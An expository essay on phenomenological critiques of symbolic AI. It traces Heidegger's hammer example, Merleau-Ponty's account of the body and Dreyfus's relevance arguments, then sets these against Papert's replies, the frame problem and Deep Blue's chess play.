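# Phenomenological critiques of AI from Dreyfus to Winograd and Flores: embodied skill and engineering practice

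## Heidegger's account of skilled activity and the AI research it was turned against

Phenomenological critics of artificial intelligence argue that a program working from explicit facts and rules cannot match ordinary human skill, because that skill depends on bodily involvement in a shared world. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. The critics drew mainly on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) and, for the role of the body, on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, began the critique in 1965, and Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores extended it to software design in 1986 with *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. They all criticized symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, which stores facts as symbols and manipulates them by programmed rules.

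In the early 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT. His students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete, since Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory nearby would soon have a machine that could know and perceive. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. RAND hired Hubert as a consultant to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon objected strongly to his report, but RAND released it anyway.

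Winograd came from AI research. At MIT he had built one of the most admired programs of the period, which obeyed commands and answered questions about a small world of toy blocks. Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile.

### The hammer

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger asks what it means for anything to be. He thinks philosophers have wrongly started with objects that have properties, since people seldom encounter the things around them that way. They usually encounter them as equipment for hammering, writing, sewing or getting about.

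A carpenter nailing boards attends to the work and hardly at all to the hammer. For Heidegger, the less she stares at the hammer and the more she uses it, the more fully she encounters it as what it is. He calls the hammer's way of being in use "readiness-to-hand", and a tool has to withdraw from notice to have it. The carpenter is still aware of what she is doing. Heidegger insists that using things has "its own kind of sight", an awareness of how everything is arranged for the job that doesn't involve inspecting objects one by one.

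When the head of the carpenter's hammer works loose, the hammer becomes conspicuous. Heidegger describes two related cases. If the hammer is missing, the nails and boards that remain become obtrusive, lying about uselessly. A crate standing against the wall is obstinate if she must deal with it before she can get on. Later writers call all of these interruptions breakdowns. The carpenter discovers the loose head by hammering, not by examining it, and she still encounters the hammer as a hammer, one that needs repair. Heidegger denies that the damage is merely a change in the properties of an object. Michael Wheeler's *Martin Heidegger* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a driver with a puncture, who encounters the tyre as the reason she is no longer driving rather than as a lump of rubber of measurable mass.

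The hammer appears as an object with a length, a weight and a composition only when somebody stops and just looks at it. Heidegger calls this "presence-at-hand". He accepts it as the way the natural sciences meet things, but holds that it comes second, when one strips away the setting in which the thing had a use. Mark Wrathall, who wrote the encyclopedia's 2025 entry, quotes in his *Notes to Martin Heidegger* a lecture in which Heidegger says that a hammer can be too heavy, too light or just right for someone using it. Outside any job, the hammer still has a weight, but it makes no sense to call it too heavy.

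The part of Heidegger's analysis that mattered most for AI is his claim that a thing has a use only within its surroundings. Strictly speaking, he says, there is no such thing as *an* equipment. The hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening, and fastening is for shelter against bad weather. These relations branch at every step, to nails and boards and to the people who will live in the house, and they end in some way of being a person, such as being a carpenter or a parent, for the sake of which everything else is done. Heidegger calls such a web of relations a "world". Nobody notices it while the work goes well. When the hammer fails, its purpose becomes explicit, and so does the whole workshop, which he says the carpenter has had in sight all along without attending to it.

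Heidegger rejects the idea, which an engineer might propose, that we can capture what a hammer is by starting with its mass and shape and adding a label such as *function: drives nails*. He argues that if we start from an object with properties, any value or function we add is one more property, and the result is still a present-at-hand thing. Adding more properties never yields the web of relations in which the hammer made sense.

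The argument is short, and Wheeler judges it incomplete at best. It does not explain why having a definite property should make something present-at-hand. Being for nailing could be a definite property that the hammer has only in certain settings. There are so many settings, each referring to others, that a full list would be extremely hard to write, but Heidegger has not shown that it would be impossible. Dreyfus later defended Heidegger by arguing that labels record *that* something is the case, while the carpenter's understanding is knowing *how* to do something, and no amount of knowing-that adds up to knowing-how. This defense works if one grants that know-how does not reduce to knowledge of facts, which many philosophers do and some do not.

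There are doubts about the description too. Wheeler thinks that perfectly transparent tool use is something of an ideal: real hammering is rarely quite smooth, and a faint awareness of one's own moving body never disappears. The scholar Carleton Christensen goes further and reads Heidegger as allowing that people always relate to the world through representations, internal states that stand for things, only not theory-like ones. In the debate about AI it was Dreyfus's Heidegger that counted, and his friend Hans Sluga describes that reading in the University of California's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus* (2020): practical engagement comes before conceptual understanding, and the body before the mind. (Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Dreyfus thought he could separate the philosophy cleanly from the politics, and Sluga was less convinced.)

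### The body, and knowledge without words

Heidegger says little about the body, remarking in *Being and Time* that it "hides a whole problematic of its own." Merleau-Ponty took up the subject in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), where he treats the living body as the place where skill resides. A practised typist can find every letter without being able to say where the letters are on the keyboard; Merleau-Ponty says the knowledge is in the hands. Skills acquired this way also change what a person perceives as worth doing, a loop he calls the intentional arc, which some later roboticists tried to build. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, supplied the term *tacit knowledge* for what people show in performance but cannot fully put into words, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is the cyclist, who stays upright by steering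 into each fall along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Few cyclists know the formula, and learning it does not teach a beginner to ride.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) found in Leibniz the view that practical skill can be written down as theory. Leibniz conceded that the most important techniques in the trades were still unwritten, but he thought someone could write them down because practice was at bottom "just another theory more complex and particular". Symbolic AI was the first serious attempt to do so.

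### Problems as symbols and search

Brey lays out the reasoning behind symbolic AI as follows. Intelligence is information processing, which requires representations of the information. The best candidates are symbols, which, like words, need not resemble what they stand for. The system handles symbols by formal rules that depend on a symbol's shape, regardless of its meaning.

A noughts-and-crosses program illustrates what "explicit" means here. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, and the program stores the board as nine symbols, each X, O or blank. It also stores the eight winning lines, such as 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, and a rule, *if two squares of a line hold X and the third is blank, put X in the third*. With X in squares 1 and 2 and square 3 empty, the rule fits the line 1-2-3, and the program plays 3 and wins. Everything used to choose the move is written down in the board, the lines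 and the rule. Replacing X with a star throughout would change nothing. If the opponent is a six-year-old whom an adult would normally let win, no symbol represents that fact, so it cannot affect the move. Someone could add a symbol for it, and then another for the next such case. How a system could pick out what matters from everything it might consider is the relevance problem, on which Dreyfus built his main argument.

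Few games have a rule for choosing every move, so programs searched through possible moves. Programmers represented a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a set of permitted steps. In a river-crossing puzzle that early programs solved, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where missionaries are present. Each state records the number of missionaries on the near bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. Only twenty states obey the rule, so a program can solve the puzzle by finding a path among them. In chess, the tree of moves and replies grows much too fast for this approach, as Claude Shannon, the inventor of information theory, recognized in 1950. He proposed that a machine explore only the important lines of play: captures, threats and forcing moves.

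Newell and Simon worked out how to prune the search by watching students do logic problems. The students used shortcuts that often helped and sometimes failed, such as trying to replace a longer expression with a shorter one. These rules of thumb, or heuristics, went into the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1957 Newell and Simon generalised the method in the General Problem Solver. This program compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If something blocks the operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

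Their example was a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his situation and his goal is distance, which a car can change. His car won't work and needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the staff he needs one, which he can do by telephone.

This closely resembles the chain from hammer to shelter, in which each thing has its place because of what it is for. But the father's morning begins with a breakdown, and that is when Heidegger would expect people to start spelling out what serves what. Simon mistook this spelling-out for the activity itself and wrote that heuristics "form the integral core of human problem-solving processes". On Heidegger's account, the chain becomes explicit when the father can't drive, and on an ordinary day he simply drives to school without running through the same steps, even quickly.

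### The forecasts of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, presenting a paper that Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. There were already machines, he said, "that think, that learn and that create", and the range of problems they could handle would in a visible future be as wide as that of the human mind. He gave four forecasts for the next ten years:

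- a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) took some relish in comparing these claims with the record. Newell and Simon's own chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. One eminent reviewer had hailed a geometry program for finding a new proof about the angles of an isosceles triangle, which the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had supposedly missed. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD. His tone stung, and Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, drafted a reply, *The Artificial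 Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his program's difficulties.

Dreyfus was right about the dates, but they prove less than he wanted. Anthony Oettinger, a machine translation pioneer who wrote the friendly preface to *What Computers Can't Do*, observed that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers when it could equally be normal for a hard problem. This was true of chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

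### Working as people do, and doing what people do

Deep Blue won by examining far more positions than any grandmaster could. It did what a champion does but in a different way, so anyone judging the phenomenological critique has to ask separately whether a machine can do what people do and whether it works the way people do.

Newell and Simon wanted both to build intelligent programs and to explain human thought, which is why their forecasts included psychology. Minsky and others did not claim that their programs reproduced human thought processes. They hoped to learn what any intelligent system must be capable of. Brey, following Dreyfus, separates the assumptions behind the two ambitions. The *psychological assumption* is that people think by manipulating symbols according to rules. The *epistemological assumption* is that everything people understand can be expressed in formal rules that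 hold regardless of context. The second could be true even if the first is false. An engineer might use Polanyi's formula to keep a riderless bicycle upright, although no cyclist has ever used it. Some early AI programs also succeeded without imitating people. Arthur Samuel's draughts program made no attempt to play like a human and beat a former Connecticut champion. Hao Wang's theorem prover used no heuristics and proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes.

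Heidegger's account of the carpenter bears directly only on whether machines work as people do. If she consults no list of facts about hammers, a program that does consult one is not working as she does. The program might still drive nails well, and even an accurate description of her experience cannot rule that out. To rule it out, Dreyfus needed a further argument, that formal rules cannot *reproduce* what she does. Brey considers this attack on the epistemological assumption Dreyfus's most important criticism. Dreyfus's claim was also narrower than his titles suggest. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, given components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he doubted that anyone could do it with a digital computer.

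## Dreyfus's argument that facts and rules cannot supply relevance

Dreyfus first made that further argument in his 1965 RAND report. He began with how people process information, but conceded that this alone would not settle the matter, because nobody could say in advance how closely clever rules of thumb might approximate a chess master's results. In the last part of the report, he therefore turned to the information itself. He argued that a digital computer works only on items that somebody has already made discrete, explicit and unambiguous, and that everyday life does not come in that form. Programmers who try to put it in that form will run into an endless list of facts, an endless series of planning programs, or a circle of definitions. Dreyfus paired each difficulty with a human ability that lets people avoid it.

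### A bet on a horse

Someone betting on a race usually looks at the horse's age, its past performance and the jockey. Dreyfus allowed that a machine confined to such facts might do fairly well, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. If the programmer adds allergies to the list, the machine also needs to know whether goldenrod is flowering near the track, and nothing about allergies would lead anyone to think of the fight.

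A machine that checks every fact that might matter never finishes, but one that leaves out some kinds of fact will sometimes lose to a person who took them into account. Dreyfus considered a remedy Newell had suggested for chess, in which the machine occasionally examines neglected possibilities at random. This is feasible in chess because the rules define every possible move. To bet on horse races, the machine would need a list of possibly relevant facts to sample from, and nobody has such a list.

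Dreyfus argued that people cope because they hold a great deal at the edge of awareness, where it affects how things look to them without their attending to it. He called this *fringe consciousness*, after a phrase of William James's. His best evidence was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then began working through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working-through "counting out", and he asked how the player had found the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers well under a hundred positions per move, too few to survey the whole board. They could answer that the player had surveyed it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting is so fast and accurate, they must explain why the player abandons it at the rook and starts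 counting slowly and deliberately. If it is poor, they must explain what he gains by switching to a conscious version of the same thing.

The question is good, but it doesn't prove his point. An unconscious process might spot undefended pieces very quickly and still be hopeless at following a long exchange.

### Planning, and the box in the pen

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their logic program a planning stage. They sorted its twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, which change an expression a lot (turning "P or P" into "P"), and four "inessential" ones, which hardly change it (turning "P or Q" into "Q or P"). The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential changes, then used that solution as an outline for the real one. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had done the sorting before the program ran. They could write another program to do it,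 but that program would need its own way of telling which operations were essential, and either a person or yet another program would have to supply it. Relying on programs alone would therefore require an endless series of them.

For problems in logic, a programmer can separate the essential from the inessential once and for all. Dreyfus thought this was impossible for the problems of daily life, because what is essential depends on the goal, and people often have only a vague sense that something is wrong until they find what puts it right. He called the human ability to make this distinction *essence/accident discrimination*; the psychologist Max Wertheimer had called it insight.

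Dreyfus's argument that definitions are circular draws on a problem in machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and fountain pens are. Bar-Hillel declared that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and that supplying a computer with a universal encyclopedia was a fantasy. Dreyfus added an objection in principle. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context is made up of other words whose meanings depend in part on that word, so a computer that must determine the meaning of every word before it can determine any of them can't begin.

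People can begin because they never need to settle anything completely. "Stand near me" means much closer when said to a child in a crowd than when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where it might mean about a mile away. The phrase is inexact in both cases but clear enough to act on. Dreyfus called this ability *ambiguity tolerance*. He thought that recognizing a face, or an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne, used all three abilities at once.

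### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus used these abilities to sort intelligent activities into four areas, with a forecast for each.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Learning nonsense syllables, getting through a maze by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal: depends on meaning and context that nobody has made explicit | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognizing distorted patterns, ill-defined problems | Totally intractable |
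| III. Simple-formal: explicit rules, few enough possibilities to calculate | Nim, noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page, proofs that a mechanical procedure can always find | Programmable, with more progress to come |
| IV. Complex-formal: explicit rules, too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, go, hard combinatorial problems, proofs that no general procedure can find | Programmable only to a small extent |

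Dreyfus meant the classification to explain AI's record. Researchers had done well in the associationistic and simple-formal areas and had assumed that the same methods would work in the other two. Dreyfus wrote that significant developments there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. In the meantime, he recommended that people and machines work together. He thought a chess player who zeroed in on an interesting part of the board and had a machine count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent.

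Dreyfus's two pessimistic forecasts have different grounds. In the non-formal area, all three difficulties apply as a matter of principle, although translation software has since become an everyday product. For chess and go, the main difficulty is the number of possibilities, and Dreyfus admitted that the line between simple and complex formal systems "need not be absolute". Faster machines could therefore undermine the forecast about chess and go more directly than the one about the non-formal area, which concerns meaning.

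### Four assumptions

By 1972 Dreyfus had a more systematic version. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus asked why researchers remained so confident after so many setbacks, and traced their confidence to four assumptions. Two of them are the psychological and epistemological assumptions about formal rules, which Brey later made central. The other two are:

- the *biological assumption*, that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons acting as something like on/off switches;
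- the *ontological assumption*, that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour can be analysed into facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Dreyfus left the biological assumption to neurophysiologists, and thought their evidence was already against it, because a nerve cell adds up incoming signals of graded strength before it fires. He also thought the assumption would give little support to Simon or Minsky even if it were true. The brain might be a vast network of randomly connected neurons, which a computer could simulate without running anything like a program of heuristic rules.

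If facts are independent, as the ontological assumption holds, no fact has significance on its own, and a rule has to supply it. Which rule applies depends on the context, and a computer can recognize the context only by applying a rule to more facts. Dreyfus gave the example of a knife, whose significance depends on whether the setting is domestic, medical or violent. In a domestic setting it normally suggests a meal, which helps to interpret what people say next. But a program has to identify the setting as domestic from features it has already selected as relevant, and it can select those only in terms of some broader context, and so on.

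Dreyfus saw two ways to stop the regress. The first was that some things might always have the same significance, as in his example of the red spot that always means mating time to a stickleback, but he could find nothing like that in human life. The second was for the programmer to draw up the hierarchy of contexts by hand, using a general sense of what matters to people. That would work up to a point, but the relevance would then come from the programmer.

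### Frames, and the frame problem

In 1974 Minsky proposed something much like that hierarchy. A *frame* is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. It has slots for the usual features of the situation (guests, presents, a cake, games) and default values for whatever the program has not yet observed. Once the program has identified a party, it needs to consider only what is in the frame. This is a serious answer to the racehorse problem because the program can use a short list for each situation instead of one endless list.

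Dreyfus objected that the program still has to choose the frame. Suppose it has frames for parties, restaurants and thousands of other situations, and it detects people at a table, a cake, and someone handing over an envelope. To determine which of these details are relevant to the choice, it would need a frame for recognizing frames, and then another for recognizing that one.

The regress argument is weaker than it looks, because a program could compare its observations with all its frames at once and choose the best match without consulting a higher frame. It would sometimes choose wrongly, as people do. The objection is stronger for situations where nobody has written a frame, or where the usual frame fits but an unusual fact, like the goldenrod, decides the matter.

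The *frame problem* is older than Minsky's frames and shares only the word with them. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, while trying to make a program reason about actions in formal logic. Suppose a robot stores the facts that the tray and the cup are in the dining room, the cup is on the tray, the cup is blue, and the lamp is on. It also has a rule that if it carries a thing to a place, the thing is then in that place. When it carries the tray to the kitchen, nothing in the rule implies that the lamp is still on or that the cup is still blue. The programmer can add a statement that carrying a tray doesn't affect lamps, and another about colours, but with 100 kinds of fact and 20 kinds of action there could be as many as 2,000 such statements, nearly all of them recording that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

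A blanket rule that anything not covered by the action rules stays as it was would give the wrong result here. The carrying rule covers only the tray, so the robot would conclude that the cup is still in the dining room. Adding a rule that things resting on a moved object move with it would handle the cup, but it would fail for a cat that jumps off the tray.

Logicians have since found economical ways to write "nothing else changes", and in its narrow form the problem is largely solved. Philosophers took up a broader version. When something happens, how does a system with millions of beliefs find the few it should revise without going through all the others to see whether they are affected? That is the relevance problem again, applied to change. (Dreyfus later argued that a being already at home in its situation never meets the frame problem at all.)

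### What Dreyfus said about chess

People who say that events refuted Dreyfus most often cite chess. In the popular story, he declared that computers would never play good chess, or could never beat a ten-year-old, and then lost to a computer himself. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked the story against the documents. The ten-year-old comes from a single game of October 1960 in the RAND report. Journalists later turned that game into a prediction, which *Newsweek* was still repeating in 1997. The sentence that critics quoted most, "no chess program can play even amateur chess", described the programs of 1965.

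In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and MacHack won easily. A computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been reporting a fact, not making a prediction.

On television, the day after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus said he had held from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find support for this in the RAND report, where he wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and chess plainly qualifies. But he had been more pessimistic about practice than he remembered. His table lists chess among "uncomputable games". In the 1972 book he reported that MacHack seemed to have "reached a point of saturation", as one would expect given the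 limitations of digital computers. Near the end of the same book he argued that game playing depends on a human way of being in a situation that was "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". He never said that computers could not play good chess, but his writing gave readers strong reasons not to expect it from the kind of machine that beat Kasparov.

### Three ways to compute a game, and one more

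Martin and Williams also reconstruct the reasoning behind the word "uncomputable". A machine might play chess by following every line to the end, by using a mathematical shortcut, or by using rules of thumb to limit the lines it examines. Dreyfus thought none of these would work.

Dreyfus was right that a chess program could not follow every line of play. Shannon had estimated that there were at least 10^120 possible games and calculated that a machine checking one every microsecond would need 10^90 years.

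Nim has a shortcut that lets a player choose winning moves without looking ahead. Players take turns removing one or more matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows hold 3, 4 and 5 matches, which in binary are 011, 100 and 101. The XOR of these numbers has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in every other column, so here it is 010. The winning strategy is always to leave the opponent with an XOR of 000. Taking two matches from the row of 3 does this, since 1, 4 and 5 are 001, 100 and 101. Whatever the opponent does next changes exactly one row, which gives at least one column an odd number of 1s, and some reply always makes every column even again. If the opponent removes the whole row of 5, for example, the player cuts the 4 down to 1. The opponent must then take one of the two remaining matches, and the player takes the last.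 Nimrod, a computer shown at the 1951 Festival of Britain, played by this method.

Nobody knows of such a shortcut for chess, and Martin and Williams note that Dreyfus gave no general argument that there couldn't be one. He focused instead on the rules used to prune the search. Rules such as not giving up a queen for a pawn hold only other things being equal, as Shannon had already remarked, and a strong player knows when to break them. Dreyfus concluded that masters could never write down, as rules for a programmer, what lets them pick out the promising lines.

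Martin and Williams argue that Deep Blue used a method Dreyfus had not considered. IBM's engineers stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When the position on the board matched a stored one, the program looked up which moves the players had chosen, how often they had chosen them, how highly ranked they were and how their games had ended. It combined these into a score and gave well-supported moves a bonus in its evaluation. Sometimes it played such a move without any search. Explicit rules and data could thus exploit know-how that nobody had made explicit, because the program drew on the grandmasters' choices and the engineers did not need them to explain those choices.

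This is a gap in Dreyfus's reasoning, though it may not be the main reason Deep Blue won. Stored games help only in positions that have occurred before, and every game eventually reaches a new one. From there Deep Blue relied on search, at up to 200 million positions a second, and on an evaluation formula that IBM's team tuned with the help of grandmasters. That looks much more like the heuristic approach Dreyfus had dismissed. His argument also conflates playing perfect chess with beating a human champion. It may well show that no machine can play perfectly, but Kasparov didn't either, and a machine only had to calculate somewhat further ahead than he did to beat him.

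### Papert's reply

Papert had made much the same complaint in 1968, when *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* circulated as a draft at MIT. The memo is very rude. Papert says that his maiden Aunt Agatha holds the same opinions about computers as Dreyfus and expresses them just as well, and he makes fun of Dreyfus for using metaphysics to argue about whether a robot could play ping-pong. But Papert also raises objections that anyone defending the 1965 argument has to answer.

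Papert's most general charge is that Dreyfus commits what Papert called the "unthinkable fallacy", taking the failure of one method, usually the most obvious one, as proof that no method exists. Against the circle of word and context, Papert offered the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Any schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1, although one could argue that neither can be determined before the other. Dreyfus had found the same kind of circle in chess, where a definition of "danger" must mention forced mates and a definition of a forced mate must mention pieces in danger. Papert answered that programmers define things in terms of themselves every day. For example, the factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and this definition works because it stops at zero.

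Papert's clearest case was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the figure point by point would perceive the lines as equal. Papert reported that some existing programs misjudged the lines in the same direction as people do. A program has to examine the space around a line to identify it, and what is there can cause errors.

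Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus asked whether computers can play chess, when Papert thought the sensible question was how well a machine of a given size can play. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny ones of the 1950s, whose programs were so little tested that Papert was almost sure they were full of errors. Dreyfus had also put draughts and chess in different areas, partly because he believed a draughts program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert estimated that a draughts player has about seven legal moves on average, which gives roughly 80 quadrillion lines at that depth. Examining them at a microsecond each would take some 2,500 years. So draughts programs did not exhaust the possibilities either, and the difference between the two games was one of degree.

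Papert's third objection is that introspection is poor evidence. That chess does not feel like calculation is no evidence about how a machine must play it, and little evidence about how the brain does. He observed that a clear blue sky looks unbroken, although the retina registers it with a mosaic of separate cells. This objection seriously weakens the argument from fringe consciousness, which starts from how zeroing in seems to the player. It is less damaging to the racehorse example, where the difficulty is the number of facts that could matter, however betting feels.

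Papert answered the racehorse example separately. Dreyfus had concluded that a machine that left out some facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any other human would too, unless he were "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective". Most people at the track do not know about the goldenrod. Dreyfus had compared the machine with an ideal bettor who overlooks nothing, and the impossibility he derived applies to people as well.

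### The telephone directory

Papert's criticism makes it hard to maintain that the RAND report shows any limit on what digital computers can do. Dreyfus himself had agreed that the brain is physical and that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, given enough memory and time. Most of the 1965 argument depends on the word "infinite", which doesn't apply to anything a bettor actually does.

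But Papert's examples do not explain how the relevant facts are selected. His simultaneous equations can be solved because somebody has written down the two that matter, whereas nobody has listed the facts that bear on "pen" in the story of the toy box, and the reader thinks of the sizes of boxes and pens unprompted. His reply about searching long lists leaves the same gap. Dreyfus had assumed that a computer must go through a list item by item, and Papert pointed to the telephone directory, where alphabetical order leads straight to the entry. This works very well for someone who already knows the name, but it does not help anyone decide whom to call.

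Papert accepted that an intelligent robot would have to distinguish the essential from the accidental, and he called ambiguity a serious practical problem for programs that handled speech, scenes or text. He thought intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge, so small programs were bound to look stupid. But the more a system knows, the more it has to ignore on any given occasion. Even if it knows which facts usually matter, it still has to select the right piece of that knowledge to use.

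Dreyfus found support on this point from an opponent, Jerry Fodor, a leading advocate of the view that the mind is a kind of computer. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus attacked Fodor at length for arguing that the nervous system must work through sequences of elementary operations. Dreyfus replied that one might as well say the planets solve differential equations to stay in their orbits. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor still held that perception and language work by computation. But he admitted that nobody had a formalism that could handle general thinking, where any belief may turn out to bear on any other, or any idea how to develop one. If someone like Dreyfus asked why we should even suppose that a digital computer could simulate such thinking, he wrote, "the answering silence would be deafening". He concluded that cognitive science had so far explained only the parts of the mind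 in which relevance is settled in advance.

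## What the body adds to perception and movement

Fodor's admission left open how people find what is relevant. Dreyfus had proposed in the seventh chapter of his 1972 book that they can do so because they have bodies. Simon expected machines to match the flexibility of the human central nervous system long before they matched human senses, hands and legs. Dreyfus doubted that the flexibility could come first. If detached reasoning grows out of perception and movement and still depends on them, a machine that cannot perceive and move will not get far with reasoning. He pointed out that computers had done best at logic, which people used to think set them apart, and worst at abilities people share with animals, such as recognizing patterns.

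### Milk, apples and drumbeats

According to Dreyfus, someone who reaches for a glass of water but picks up milk by mistake tastes neither at the first sip. For a moment she has a mouthful of something she can't identify and wants to spit it out. When "milk" occurs to her, she recognizes the taste, and only then can she tell whether the milk is fresh or sour. On this account, perception starts with an expectation of the whole, which affects how the details seem, rather than assembling the whole from details. The same film on an apple, for example, looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who believes it is fresh.

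Dreyfus saw that a programmer would describe this as guessing and checking, in which a computer tries one hypothesis after another and keeps whichever fits the data best. He thought the comparison failed because the computer's data stay fixed while it tries its hypotheses, whereas the drinker has no definite taste to check "milk" against until she has thought of milk. She doesn't try "petrol" first because she is at a meal, which limits what she expects before she tastes anything.

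Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, called this surrounding sense of the situation the *outer horizon*. He also described an *inner horizon*, the aspects of a thing that people are aware of without perceiving them directly. Someone looking at the front of a house sees a house with some sort of back and some sort of interior, and fills in the details later. Dreyfus's argument depends on this expectation being indefinite. The viewer has no list of possible backs in mind, but she would not accept just anything as the back.

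Dreyfus took another example from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who observed that the beats of a rhythm get their meaning from a pattern that never exists all at once. The listener carries the pattern as an intention, which Neisser treated as a kind of plan. Dreyfus objected that one can write down a plan separately from the things it arranges, while a rhythm is nothing apart from its beats. It is true that no beat is syncopated by itself, but this proves little, because something can depend on its place in a whole and still be easy to write down. A syncopated beat falls off the regular pulse, and ordinary musical notation records both the beat and the pulse.

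### "Do that again"

Husserl had located these expectations in the mind, but Merleau-Ponty, and Dreyfus after him, located them in the body. A listener catches a rhythm by being set to move with it, and this "body-set" exists only in actually anticipating the beats. To feel that a cloth is silk, a person has to move her hand in a certain way and expect certain things. Until she has learned how, she has only confused sensations.

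What the body learns through one sense or limb also transfers to others. People can recognize a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to list the surface's visual and tactile features separately, then work out what the two lists had in common. He also thought people check their perceptions differently from computers, by noticing whether they are coping with the thing in front of them. What counts as coping depends on what they are trying to do.

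Dreyfus made a similar case about movement. While he was writing, Minsky's group at MIT was building a mechanical shoulder, arm and hand with a television camera for an eye. The group had already programmed a simple arm to pick up blocks by locating the block and the hand in space and bringing them together. This was difficult because two points that are close together in space can require completely different arm positions. For example, a person touching her ear can't scratch her back just by reaching a little further. The program had to calculate how to handle these abrupt changes in position, and each additional joint required more calculation. Dreyfus repeated a rumour that an arm with six independent ways of moving, which Minsky had built by 1965, had still never moved under a program's control.

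His alternative begins with a person waving a hand at random. She needs no geometry because she isn't aiming at anything. Then her hand happens to touch something, which satisfies a need to get hold of things. She can now repeat whatever she did, this time in order to touch an object, and her only principle is "Do that again." A physicist could describe the movement with equations, but the equations play no part in producing it.

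Dreyfus's account is only a sketch. Repeating a movement exactly would not work if the object were a foot further to the left, so the person has to adapt the movement, and Dreyfus does not explain how. He says that people refine and reorganize such movements, and he cites Jean Piaget's studies of how children's motor skills develop.

### Three functions and a concession

Dreyfus concluded that the body does three things that no digital program did, or that anyone had yet conceived of programming:

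- it anticipates what is coming in a partly indeterminate way, as with the back of the house;
- it anticipates a whole, which gives the details their meaning and which the details shape in turn;
- it transfers this anticipation from one sense to another and from one limb to another.

Dreyfus held that all intelligent behaviour rests on bodily skills, so for him the question of whether AI was possible became whether anyone could build an artificial agent with a body. He conceded that someone might build one from components sufficiently like ours, but he did not extend this concession to a digital computer running heuristic rules, even one on wheels with manipulators.

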